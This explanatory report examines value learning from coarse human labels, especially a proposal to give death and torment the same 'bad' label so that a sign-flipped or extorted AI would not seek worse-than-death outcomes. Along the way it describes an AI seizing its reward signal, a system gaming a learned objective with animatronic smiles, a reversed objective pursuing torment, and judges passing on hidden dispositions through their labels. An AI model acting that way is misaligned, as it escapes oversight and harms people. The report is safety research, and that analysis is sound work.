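# Coarse Human Labels in Value Learning: What a System Learns When Death and Worse Than Death Share One Label

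## What is a coarse label, and how does a system learn values from labels?

Value learning is the part of AI safety research that tries to have a system learn its goals from evidence about what people want, instead of having programmers write them by hand. The evidence is often a set of labels. People look at an example, such as a description of an outcome, a recording of a robot or a paragraph of text, and mark it good or bad or give it a grade. Training fits a scoring rule, called the learned objective, to those labels, and the system then acts to raise its score. The true value function, or V, is the full ranking that the people concerned would endorse, with a number for each outcome.

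Labels are nearly always cruder than the values behind them. Someone with one button for "good" and one for "bad" cannot record that one bad outcome is far worse than another. This is usually a minor problem, but it matters more at the very bottom of the scale, where some outcomes, such as lasting torment, rank below the quick death of everyone. A single "bad" label covers both, and the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, suggested merging them on purpose. Judging that idea depends on understanding how a system learns a goal from labels.

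### Learning to rate outcomes

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares (2015) called the approach inductive value learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, released the paper as the last of six reports on its research agenda.

Soares first describes what goes wrong when people specify the goal themselves. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple recogniser to detect positive human emotion in faces, voices and body language, and then building a system that takes whatever actions lead to the most recognised emotion. The highest-scoring plan under that goal is to manufacture vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. The goal doesn't include the size or moral worth of the smiling objects, so a search for the maximum ignores both. Adding restrictions doesn't help much. If the designers require real humans, the next-best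 plan is to drug them, and if the designers also forbid drugs, it is to stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly.

Soares's alternative borrows from image recognition. Nobody can write down a rule for picking out cats in a video, but a recogniser can learn one from labelled pictures. An inductive value learner would learn to judge outcomes in the same way. Soares imagines a system that builds a causal model of the world from a large amount of data and uses it to predict what each available action would lead to. The system rates the predicted outcomes by some method and takes the action that leads to the best one. Labelled examples change how it rates possible outcomes.

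Soares argues for labelling outcomes rather than having a user press a reward button, because a sufficiently intelligent system working for a reward signal would behave as intended only until it could seize control of the signal. Labels on states of the world avoid this problem, but the system has to find the labelled thing in its own model. Suppose programmers want diamond and label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. If the system later replaces its atomic physics with a nuclear model that contains only protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find no carbon and become indifferent between nearly all outcomes.

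A learner can also fit a feature that nobody intended. In a parable that Soares retells, a classifier learns to distinguish photographs of woods hiding a tank from photographs of empty woods, and it does very well on photographs held back from training. It then fails on new photographs because it had learned to detect brightness: the original tank photographs were taken on a cloudy day and the empty ones on a sunny day. This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of contradictory versions and traces them to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. The essay accepts that the underlying problem is real but argues that the story exaggerates it.

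In the value-learning version, the training set rates happy people high and people in pointless suffering low. "Human-shaped things proclaiming happiness" also fits those data, so the system could rate the animatronic figures high, because no one thought to include one with a low rating. Soares therefore wants a learner that detects dimensions on which its data provide little information and asks its operators about them. The first of eight research topics in Taylor (2016) is a version of this, training a system to detect cases whose classification the training data leave highly under-determined.

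### Label schemes and coarse labels

A label scheme is a function L from outcomes to a short list of labels. A label is coarse when outcomes with different values share it, so that L(x) = L(y) for some outcomes x and y whose values, V(x) and V(y), differ. A scheme's granularity is how many levels of value it distinguishes and where the boundaries between them lie.

The example below uses four outcomes. The values of V are illustrative, and setting death at zero is only a convention.

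| Outcome | V | Four-level scheme | Two-label scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100 | excellent | good |
| Survivable injury | 40 | acceptable | good |
| Quick death of everyone | 0 | terrible | bad |
| Lasting torment | -1000 | worst | bad |

In the two-label scheme, "bad" is coarser than "good" because it covers a range of 1,000, while "good" covers a range of 60. The boundaries between labels matter as well as the number of labels. A two-label scheme with only torment under "bad" would keep the distinction between death and torment.

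The four-level scheme preserves the order of the outcomes but not the spacing, so someone has to choose a number for each label. If a designer uses the evenly spaced numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0, the gap between death and torment is the same as the gap between flourishing and injury. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a real scheme of this kind, in which people mark an action as good, as bad, as reaching the goal or as permanently failing it. Its designers assign a number to each of the four classes and fit a reward model, a network that outputs a score, to those numbers.

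Computer scientists have studied coarse labels mostly in image recognition, where one annotator writes "husky" and a less expert one writes "dog" or "animal". *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) arranges such labels in a tree and coarsens a label by moving it up towards the root. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels* (Fotakis, Kontonis and colleagues, 2021) uses a more general definition, in which the fine labels are divided into groups and the labeller reports only the group. The paper uses a number α between 0 and 1 to measure how much information survives the grouping. This measure relies on the total variation distance between two distributions over the fine labels, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set of labels. A labelling process preserves information at level α if, for every pair of distributions, grouping leaves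 at least α times the original distance. When α is above zero, the paper's algorithm can learn from coarse labels essentially anything efficiently learnable from fine ones by standard statistical methods, and the number of examples it needs grows polynomially in 1/α.

If every outcome in one set of examples is death and every outcome in another is torment, the distance between the two sets with fine labels is 1, the maximum. Under the two-label scheme, every outcome in both sets is labelled "bad" and the distance is 0, so no positive α works and the guarantee no longer applies.

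The distinction is easy to recover, however. Fotakis and colleagues give the example of a dog expert who lumps all cats together and a cat expert who lumps all dogs together. Each labels half of the pictures, so α is one half. Similarly, if a random tenth of the labels came from people using the four-level scheme, α would be one tenth. The learner would need more data, but could in principle recover the distinction. *Learning from Indirect Observations* (2019) reports a similar result in practice. Learning fine categories from coarse labels alone was infeasible, but adding a small number of fine labels brought accuracy close to that of training on many fine labels. Anyone who wants to merge death and torment on purpose therefore needs practically every labeller to follow the rule.

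A deliberate merger also differs from the missing animatronic figures. There the training set had no example of the relevant kind, and a careful learner might notice the gap and ask. A coarse label leaves no visible gap, because examples of death and of torment are both present and share the same label. A learner that takes the labels at face value would conclude that the difference between death and torment doesn't matter.

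### Levels of value and stretches of time

"Granularity" has a second meaning in this literature that is easily confused with the first. Kaufmann and colleagues use it for the stretch of behaviour that a person judges, such as a whole episode, a segment or a single step. Judging whole episodes gives the labeller more context, but the learner must then work out which step deserved the credit or blame. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats time and value as separate dimensions. For example, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a robot's entire afternoon covers a long stretch with two levels of value, while a score out of ten for one arm movement covers a short stretch with ten levels.

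Death and torment can end up with different values even when they share a label, if the label is applied to each time step. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error against a reward, usually adds up the rewards from each step. Suppose each step labelled "bad" counts for -1. A quick death might take one such step and end the episode, while lasting torment takes hundreds and so has a far lower total, even though labellers only ever used the word "bad". To keep the two values equal, a designer would have to label whole outcomes or make sure the totals match.

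### Two ways to turn labels into a score

The simplest way to get a score from two labels is to train a classifier. For each outcome x the network computes a number s(x), which can take any value, and converts it into a probability that the label is "good":

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-s(x)))

Training adjusts the network so that p is high for examples with the label "good" and low for examples with the label "bad". Turning the formula round gives

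s(x) = log( p(x) / (1 - p(x)) )

The quantity on the right is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "good" to the probability of "bad". It is 0 when the probability of "good" is one half, about 4.6 at 99%, about -4.6 at 1% and about -6.9 at 0.1%. The classifier gives one of two answers, but the underlying score is continuous, so two outcomes classified as "bad" can have quite different scores. Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a working example, the outcome reward model, which learns from solutions marked correct or incorrect and outputs a probability of correctness using the formula above.

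The more common method uses comparisons. A person sees two items, A and B, and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, named after a statistical paper of 1952, assumes that each item has a hidden score r and that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) - r(A)))

If the scores are equal, the probability that A is chosen is one half. If A is ahead by 1, it is about 73%, and if A is ahead by 3, it is about 95%. Only the differences between scores matter, as Lambert notes, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

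Each answer here is binary, but the data need not be coarse, because enough comparisons will put all four outcomes in order. The equivalent of a coarse label is a rule that raters treat death and torment as a tie. If they then choose between the two by tossing a coin, the fitted scores come out equal. The scores also reflect how reliably people choose, not how much is at stake. If 95% of raters prefer death to torment and 95% prefer flourishing to injury, the model assigns both pairs a gap of about 2.9, although the gaps in V are 1,000 and 60.

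How much this matters depends on the use. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that getting the order right is enough for some purposes, such as generating several answers and keeping the best. It isn't enough for a system that weighs risks. By the values in the table, a 90% chance of flourishing with a 10% chance of torment is worth 90 - 100 = -10, well below a guaranteed injury at 40. If torment were valued at -10 instead, the order of the four outcomes would be the same, but the gamble would be worth 89.

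*ThoughtProbe* (2025), a paper on steering a language model's reasoning with a classifier, shows that log-odds put items in the same order as Bradley-Terry scores if "good" means winning against a randomly drawn competitor. This strong assumption does not hold when labellers mark both death and torment "bad" by rule, because torment would lose such contests more often than death, yet both get the same label.

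### How such a score trains a language model

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) extended an argument about image classifiers to reward models. If a network can learn to distinguish cats from dogs given enough labelled data, it seems reasonable to expect that a reward model can also learn the fuzzy concepts in a user's intentions. The paper explicitly states this as an assumption. The method that grew out of such work is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

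Lambert describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt and fit a reward model to those choices, typically by adding a small layer to a language model so that it outputs one number for a prompt and its answer. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is at best a proxy for what people want, so developers also have to limit the optimisation to keep the model from drifting towards bad answers that score well.

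RLHF is now one of several training methods. Lambert also lists instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Scores from human preferences remain important for tasks without such a check, where they shape tone and other qualities that are hard to specify.

Soares's proposed system rates predicted states of the world and uses those ratings whenever it acts. The standard recipe instead uses a reward model during training to rate pieces of text. A rater who rejects an answer is judging text, so what the resulting score implies about actual death or torment depends on how the network generalises from that text.

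## Why would anyone give death and worse than death the same label?

Designers normally want labels to carry as much information as possible. Yudkowsky wants them to carry less because he worries about errors. A system that has learned exactly what people value has also learned what they most dread, and a small fault could make the system pursue it.

Yudkowsky defines a hyperexistential risk as an AI that produces something worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. His principle is that the design of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most things people can, should be far from any such AI in design space, the set of all systems that someone could build. Two designs are close in this space if a small change turns one into the other. "Separation" here means how many errors, or how unlikely an error, it would take to turn the intended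 system into one that seeks worse-than-death outcomes.

### Reversing the objective

Even if programmers write down V exactly and build an AGI to maximise it, a system that maximises -V differs from theirs by only one sign. The table applies a sign flip to the four outcomes from the previous section. The four-level scheme scores them from 3 down to 0, and the two-label scheme scores "good" as 1 and "bad" as 0.

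| Outcome | V, reversed | Four levels, reversed | Two labels, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | -100 | -3 | -1 |
| Survivable injury | -40 | -2 | -1 |
| Quick death of everyone | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| Lasting torment | 1000 | 0 | 0 |

A system that maximises the reversed V pursues torment. So does one that maximises the reversed four-level scheme, even though the spacing between its levels is badly wrong, because a maximiser picks whatever ranks highest and the scheme keeps V's order. With two labels the reversed system is still catastrophic, but death and torment tie at the top, so nothing in the objective favours torment. The merger therefore doesn't make a sign flip safe, since at best the result is human extinction instead of torment.

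### Threats

Yudkowsky's other worry is extortion. An extorter looks for the outcome that the system would give up the most to avoid, and if the system holds V exactly, that outcome is the one with the lowest value under V.

Suppose the world is at "flourishing" and meeting the extorter's demand would be half as large a loss to the system as everyone's death. A system that weighs expected losses gives in to a threat of death only if it puts the probability that the extorter will carry it out above 50%. Torment would be a loss of 1,100 instead of 100, so a threat of torment works at any probability above about 4.5%. With two labels, death and torment count as equal losses, so both threats need a probability above 50%. Threatening torment then gains the extorter nothing extra, and torment probably takes more effort to carry out.

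If a system reliably ignored threats, nobody would have much reason to make them. Yudkowsky's argument applies when the designers aren't sure they have built such a system. Even then, merging the labels protects only against threats aimed at the system. An extorter could still threaten the human operators, who know that torment is worse than death.

### Adding a decoy

One repair is to keep V and give the system something even worse to avoid. Yudkowsky considers a utility function U = V + W, where W makes the creation of a piece of paper with a particular meaningless number on it the worst possible event. If a cosmic ray then flips the sign of U, the system fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extorter would also threaten to make the paper.

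Yudkowsky argues that this fails because the system has a reason to remove W. Nobody would produce the paper if U didn't single it out, so a system that wants to prevent the paper can do so by building a successor without W, for the same reason that led the designers to add W. U is therefore not reflectively consistent, meaning that a system that acts on it would choose to replace it.

His amended decoy is a kind of event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would let the event happen, so the system has some reason to keep W. But W is then hard to weight. It has to be strong enough to outrank torment after a sign flip, yet without the flip the system must spend only a little effort on preventing the event. If torment counts as -1,000 and the decoy as -2,000, cutting the decoy's probability by five percentage points counts as much as the gap between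 flourishing and everyone's death. The event therefore has to be very easy to prevent.

The formula has two further weaknesses. First, a reversed sum is highest when both parts are at their worst, so a system that could make one piece of paper and also torment everyone would do both. The decoy helps only if making more of it keeps raising the reversed sum and uses up resources that torment would need. Second, if the error reverses V before the program adds W, the result is -V + W, which still rewards torment.

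### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, develops a similar idea as a response to extortion. He credits Caspar Oesterheld with first raising it in conversation, and describes Yudkowsky's decoy as an instance of it. In his example, Alice cares about survival and Bob might threaten to kill her, so she adopts an extra goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If she cares about this enough, and Bob knows it, he can threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still lose money to him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a sphere rather than killing her.

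For this to work, the new goal shouldn't distract Alice when nobody is threatening her, which is why the sphere is so specific. Bob must also believe that she cares about it. The goal shouldn't make her much easier to threaten, which would invite extortion, or much harder, which would give threateners a reason to punish her for adopting it. Bob might threaten her life and the sphere together to raise the stakes, so Baumann suggests a goal without an upper limit, such as one that counts larger spheres as worse.

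Baumann accepts that Alice might want to drop the sphere or replace it with another surrogate, but he doesn't think this defeats the idea. She could care about keeping her new goals for their own sake, though he admits it isn't clear how to build in that commitment. He also points to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best policy for responding to situations instead of the best act at each moment. If taking threats about spheres seriously is the best policy, such an agent will do so without changing its goals.

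In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that people infer what an agent wants from what it does, so an agent that devotes no resources to avoiding platinum spheres will struggle to convince anyone that it fears them. Bob may also have private information that makes the original threat more attractive to him.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried the idea on language models, with preventing people from burning money as the surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on negative advertising, and an equally costly threat to burn the money. They wanted a model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it originally gave in to the first. A simple prompt explaining surrogate goals did poorly. Fine-tuning, which means further training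 on examples, came closest. A three-step procedure did nearly as well. In it, a model detects a money-burning threat, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and then answers the rewritten version in a fresh context with no mention of surrogate goals.

The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios that involved burning money but no threat, it moved the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned models. The models were older ones, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They could only give in to a threat or refuse, and no live opponent chose which threat to make. The experiment shows that a model can treat two threats alike, which is only part of deflecting a real extorter. Work on the theory continues in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), which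 studies a more general family of agreements that leave every party better off however the original conflict would have gone.

A surrogate can act as a decoy for a sign-flipped system only if the designer puts it inside the objective. The three-step procedure and Baumann's updateless agent leave the original objective unchanged, so reversing that objective has the same result as it would without the surrogate. A coarse label differs from both kinds of surrogate because it removes the distinction between death and torment from the objective instead of adding something worse.

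Baumann also reports that Robert Miles asked whether any utility function is good when maximised and not bad when minimised. The researcher Stuart Armstrong replied with a function that assigns 1 to one excellent outcome, -1 to another, and 0 to everything else. Under certain assumptions about which mixtures of outcomes the system can bring about, maximising and minimising this function both lead to an excellent outcome. But the designers would have to specify two excellent outcomes, which is most of the original problem.

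### A system that never learns the worst

Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous information out. He proposes an early task AGI, a powerful general system that carries out limited jobs for its operators rather than pursuing human values as a whole. It would avoid side effects in general, except those its operators have whitelisted. Torture isn't on the whitelist, so the system would avoid it without needing a description of torture as the worst outcome. Reversing its objective, even after removing parts of it, would not give it a goal worse than making paperclips.

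Yudkowsky thinks nothing could separate the system from ordinary catastrophe, because anything powerful enough to save the world is close to something that would destroy it. He compares this to a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17, which is very close in design to one that answers -34. Nobody worries much about that closeness, because engineers can work on preventing the error. For extinction, preventing errors may be the best anyone can do. He thinks worse-than-death outcomes are different because they are a much smaller target. Designers can stay well away from them, and he thinks this is worth doing even if their probability was already tiny.

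He concludes that an early task AGI shouldn't try to infer human values in general, because a system with the goal of learning everything people value has the information it needs to find what they value least. This counts against the ambitious form of Soares's inductive value learning, in which a system learns to rate outcomes of every kind.

This report is about an exception to Yudkowsky's objection. He says the objection might not apply to a task AGI that learns from human-labelled examples, if the labellers aren't trying to distinguish within "dead or worse" and give all such cases the same "bad" label. In his version, labellers would also put all bad fates that are better than death in a separate category, which the system would notice and describe to its operators. This category would include survivable injury, which the two-label example counts as good. The operators could then decide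 how bad a particular injury was, so the system would not need a full ranking.

Yudkowsky claims that giving death and worse than death the same label would move the design substantially further from hyperexistential catastrophe. He calls this a first step and warns that simple errors might still end up identifying the true V in a way that affects the system's goals, but he doesn't describe those errors.

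Yudkowsky later returned to the idea in fiction. *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* describes a list he was writing of principles for a limited AI that carries out one task without destroying the world. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces the list, which the fictional civilisation of dath ilan uses. In one entry, he again warns that a single sign flip or successful threat could make a system built to maximise people's true values minimise them instead. Other entries add protections that the 2017 article barely mentions. The system should learn only what its task requires, and it should not model other minds in detail. Its utilities should run from 0 to 1, so that no outcome seems vastly worse than the ordinary ones it deals with. Limiting the range would weaken threats, but it wouldn't fix a sign flip on its own, because torment would still be at the bottom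 of the scale and a flip would move it to the top.

### How small is the target?

The argument depends on worse-than-death outcomes being rare among the things a faulty system might do. People were already arguing about this in 2012. *The AI design space near the FAI*, a draft posted that year on the forum LessWrong, claimed that designs close to a friendly AI (FAI) could be more dangerous than designs with no attempt at friendliness. One of its examples is an AI that loves humanity, decides that everyone needs to be put down like a sick old dog, and releases a virus that makes people blissfully happy until they die. One commenter argued that as designs approach friendliness, they can become much worse than random AIs that merely kill everyone, and that human error makes it almost certain that people will build either a bad random AI or a monstrous near miss. Another replied that people aren't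 reliable enough to get that close and are far more likely to build an AI that just kills them.

That reply supports the idea of a small target but also makes it less important, because a reversed V isn't much of a danger if nobody can write V into a system. Brian Tomasik draws this as a curve in his essay on near misses on the website Reducing Suffering. The risk of a near miss is about zero with no alignment research, because nobody has pointed the system at human values, and zero with perfect research, because the system doesn't miss. The risk peaks somewhere in between, and Tomasik doesn't claim to know which side of the peak the world is on.

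Closeness also depends on the kind of error. *Superintelligence 12*, part of a discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, compares two ways for a satellite navigator to fail. If the driver types the wrong address, the navigator gives good directions to the wrong place, but if someone connects the wires wrongly, it will more likely stop working. Most random damage to an AI probably resembles the crossed wires, whereas a sign flip resembles the wrong address because it leaves the planning intact and changes only the goal. In 2019 a bug of this kind at OpenAI trained a language model towards the text that its raters most disliked.

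To make such errors less likely, Tomasik suggests error-correcting memory, sanity checks, and separate teams that each write down the objective. He also notes that people easily make similar mistakes. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a fraudulent email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. A correct reply or gibberish would have done no harm.

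A system can also cause terrible suffering when every sign is correct. Tomasik imagines people asking an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but the AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it creates vast numbers of minds with severe mental illness. He expects each mind in such a world to suffer far less than in one that a reversed AI had optimised for torment, but the world could still be horrifying. Lukas Gloor had already listed a similar case under the heading "near misses" in *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016).

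Merging the bad labels doesn't help in this case, because the mistake is in what the system learned from the "good" examples. Yudkowsky's task AGI avoids the problem because nobody asks it to fill the universe with anything. Tomasik makes a related point about moral theories that count only happiness and ignore suffering. Reversing such a goal wouldn't produce torment, because its minimum is no happiness at all, but the goal itself would still lead an AI to create the damaged minds. A coarse "bad" label likewise removes distinctions at the bottom of the scale without correcting any mistake at the top.

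### Suffering as a side effect

Yudkowsky assumes that an AI indifferent to human values would mostly just kill people. Gloor is less confident of that. An uncontrolled AI might run huge numbers of worker programs that can suffer. It might simulate the evolution of life to learn about human psychology or alien civilisations, in enough detail for the simulated creatures to feel pain. It might also fight other AIs over resources. It could do all of this without having a goal that involves suffering. Gloor argues that an AI without an explicit preference against suffering would create suffering minds for even a slight benefit to its objectives.

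He adds that an AI wanting as many paperclips as possible has a reason not to waste resources on simulations, while one that only wants to protect a single paperclip reaches its goal easily and has a great deal left over. A task AGI also has a limited goal, so it might resemble the paperclip protector if its limits on side effects failed. While those limits hold, it wouldn't run planet-sized simulations at all.

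The two positions disagree mainly about whether to give an AI an explicit aversion to suffering. Gloor sees the aversion as a protection, while Yudkowsky sees it as a danger because a sign flip would make the AI pursue the worst outcome. Which matters more depends on how likely a sign flip is and how much suffering an indifferent system would cause by accident. Tomasik gives a rough calculation. Suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering can then remove at most that millionth, whereas a sign flip would produce all the suffering possible. If the probability of a sign flip is above one in a million, the teaching does more harm than good.

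Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic, and its result depends heavily on the guess about how much suffering an indifferent AI would produce. If it would produce a thousandth of the possible suffering instead of a millionth, the break-even probability rises to one in a thousand. Nobody has good estimates for any of these numbers. Still, the calculation shows why Yudkowsky cares about tiny probabilities and why indifference isn't automatically the safe choice. Tomasik suspects that concern about suffering is positive overall, at least among people who can do further research on such questions, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AGI.

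### Other sources of the missing information

The merger also assumes that the system has no other way to learn which bad outcomes are worse. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article found this hard to picture, since value is mostly relative. To learn that someone values being free of pain, a system has to compare that state with being in pain, so it learns about both.

The objection is strong against a system that infers values by watching people, who go to great lengths to avoid torture and sometimes choose death over it. It is weaker against a system that learns from labels. A labeller who marks health as good and both death and torment as bad has ranked health above both, but hasn't ranked death against torment.

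However, a capable system would learn about the world from much more than its labels, and a model trained on ordinary human writing has been exposed to a great deal about fates worse than death. Yudkowsky's caveat is only about V affecting the system's goals, and a system could know that people dread torment without its objective using that fact. Keeping the fact out of the objective offers some protection if the objective's sign is flipped. It offers less if an error connects the objective to the system's general knowledge, for example by replacing "avoid what the labellers marked bad" with "seek what people would most hate".

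The dath ilan list deals with this directly by restricting the system's knowledge and its modelling of minds. A system that has learned only about molecular machinery can't look up what people fear most. The label rule makes most sense as one part of such a design. Without those restrictions, it would have to prevent much more by itself.

### What developers train instead

Current assistants are a long way from the design Yudkowsky had in mind. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Max Harms of MIRI, writes that most people in AI are trying to give their systems good values. Harms instead wants an AGI that has no views of its own about how the world should be, defers entirely to its operators, and doesn't mind if they modify it or shut it down. According to Wiblin, no AI company is working on this strategy. Wiblin is summarizing a critic's position, and Harms's design isn't identical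 to a whitelisted task AGI, but both lack a full account of what people value, which is the similarity that matters here.

In the ordinary training methods that Lambert describes, nobody tells the raters who compare answers to treat death and torment as a tie. If one answer describes a quick death with some restraint and another dwells on torture, raters can prefer the first, and each such choice gives the reward model some of the information that Yudkowsky wanted to leave out. To follow his advice, a developer would have to write an explicit rule for these comparisons and apply it to a model already trained on text about both.

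## How can a score trained on two labels still rank the outcomes inside one of them?

Giving death and torment the same label doesn't directly control the learned objective, so a score fitted to two labels can still come out lower for torment than for death. This can happen because the network extends a trend from milder cases, because labellers compare both outcomes with a third one, or because they hesitate more over one than the other. A sign flip would then make the system seek torment, just as it would if labellers had given the two outcomes separate labels.

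### Extending a trend

Suppose outcomes differ in only two ways: the share of people alive (a, from 0 to 1) and the amount of suffering (s, from 0 to 10). Labellers call each outcome good or bad, and a classifier fitted to their labels learns the log-odds

f = -2 + 4a - s

| Outcome | a | s | f | Probability of "good" | Class | f, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 1 | 0 | 2 | 88% | good | -2 |
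| Survivable injury | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% | good | -1 |
| Quick death of everyone | 0 | 0 | -2 | 12% | bad | 2 |
| Lasting torment | 1 | 10 | -8 | 0.03% | bad | 8 |

Labels on fairly mild cases determine how the score ranks death against torment, even though no labeller has said which is worse. The ranking comes from the boundary between the labels, where f is zero. When everyone is alive, the labellers accept suffering up to 2. When nobody suffers, they accept the deaths of up to half the people. Losing half the people therefore counts as much as 2 units of suffering. If the same rate of exchange holds everywhere, losing everyone counts as much as 4 units, and torment, which involves 10, is far worse than death.

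How much this matters depends on how the designer uses f. If the system uses only the class, death and torment stay tied after a sign flip, but if it uses the log-odds, the reversed score is 2 for death and 8 for torment. More suffering always raises that score, so a maximiser would push suffering as high as it could. If the designer converts the log-odds to probabilities, a system that maximises the probability of "bad" still prefers torment (99.97%) to death (88%), though it would give up much less to get it.

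Designers have a good reason to use the log-odds anyway. If the reward depends only on the class, a system gains nothing from halving the suffering in a bad outcome unless that moves the outcome across the boundary. Training also works better when small improvements bring small rewards.

One compromise is to put a floor under the score at -2, so that torment can't score below death. This keeps the differences among better outcomes, but it works only if the program applies the floor before the sign of f flips. If the sign flips first, torment scores 8 and the floor has no effect. The class is safer in this respect because death and torment fall on the same side of zero whichever step comes first.

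The straight-line trend is only one possibility. Suppose suffering above 4 no longer lowers the score. Every outcome keeps its label, but torment now scores -2, the same as death. If suffering above 3 no longer lowers the score, the labels are again unchanged, but torment scores -1 and a reversed system prefers death. All three versions fit the labels equally well. Which one a network learns depends on its architecture, training and what it learned beforehand.

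### Comparing both outcomes with a third

Reward models for language models usually learn from comparisons. A developer who wanted to merge death and torment could remove every pair that compares the two. Raters might still compare each with a survivable injury. Suppose they choose death over the injury 20% of the time, perhaps because some would rather die than live with it, and torment over the injury 2% of the time.

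In the Bradley-Terry model, each percentage gives the difference between two scores:

r(death) - r(injury) = log(0.20 / 0.80) = -1.39

r(torment) - r(injury) = log(0.02 / 0.98) = -3.89

Torment scores about 2.5 units below death, so the model predicts that raters would choose death over torment about 92% of the time, although nobody asked them to compare the two.

Adding direct comparisons between death and torment doesn't fix this, even if raters follow the rule by choosing at random. If raters make these comparisons as often as they compare each outcome with the injury, the best-fitting gap shrinks from 2.5 to about 0.3, but death still scores higher, and a maximiser will act on even a small difference. The scores come out equal only if raters also choose death and torment equally often against everything else. A rater who applies the rule when the two appear together has no obvious reason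 to think of it when only one appears.

This route depends on some raters picking death or torment over the injury. If nobody ever does, both percentages are zero. Training then lowers both scores for as long as it runs, and the comparisons don't show which should be lower. And if raters avoid torment more often than death only because its descriptions are more vivid, its score still ends up lower.

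Reward models normally compare answers to the same prompt. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* that the raw scores have no clear meaning outside such a comparison. If death appears only in answers to one prompt and torment only in answers to another, adding a constant to every score under one prompt changes none of the predicted choices. The comparisons alone then don't determine whether death or torment scores higher, so the order depends on how the network generalises.

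### Hesitation and disagreement

Labels on single outcomes can reveal the same order if people don't always agree. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people label a description of everyone's quick death "good", while only 5 of 1,000 give torment that label. Some who chose "good" may have misread the text or clicked the wrong button. A classifier that matches these frequencies gives "good" log-odds of -2.9 for death and -5.3 for torment. It can learn this from fewer than 1,000 labels per description because a network also learns from similar descriptions.

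The method fails when disagreement is too rare. If the true rates were 0.5% for death and 0.05% for torment, a hundred labels for each would include no "good" labels more than half the time. If three labellers judge each outcome and the majority decides, the 5% in the first example falls to 0.7% and the 0.5% falls to about 0.007%. This widens the gap in log-odds from 2.3 to 4.6, but the learner needs far more examples to detect it. A large enough panel would remove nearly all the disagreement.

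Real labellers often disagree on difficult questions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four pieces of text. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and they agreed with their hired labellers on only 38% of the questions about positive sentiment. But many of those texts were very similar, and people would presumably hesitate much less over whether to call everyone's death good.

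Labels from an AI judge can carry unintended information too. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge could pass its fondness for an animal to another model solely through its choices between number sequences, though the effect was uneven. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found a similar effect from a judge's numerical scores in 17 of 48 settings. Both experiments used small models. Kim and Choi also tested judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and found that undesirable dispositions could show up in the trained model's own answers. A developer therefore has reason to check a judge's pattern of choices as well as its instructions.

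### When the labels determine the order

The role of hesitation follows from a short general result. Suppose the probability that labellers call an outcome good depends only on its true value:

P(good | x) = g(V(x))

If g is strictly increasing, an outcome with a higher V always has a higher probability of the label "good". The log-odds rise with that probability, so they rank all outcomes in the same order as V, including outcomes that nearly everyone calls bad. They don't generally recover the spacing between values of V, because many different increasing functions g give the same order.

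If g is flat over some range, the result no longer applies there. Yudkowsky's rule would make g flat for death and everything worse, because labellers must always call those outcomes bad. If they follow the rule perfectly, P(good) is 0 for both death and torment, so their labels on those outcomes don't distinguish the two. Only extrapolation from other outcomes can then rank them.

Between these two cases, the order can be found in principle, but finding it may take an enormous amount of data. If we multiply f by a number β before converting it to a probability, labellers call death good 12% of the time at β = 1. At β = 5, they do so about once in 22,000 labels, and they practically never call torment good. As β increases further, the labels approach the noiseless ones studied in one-bit compressed sensing. *Exact Recovery of Sparse Binary Vectors from Generalized Linear Measurements* (2025)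 describes this limit.

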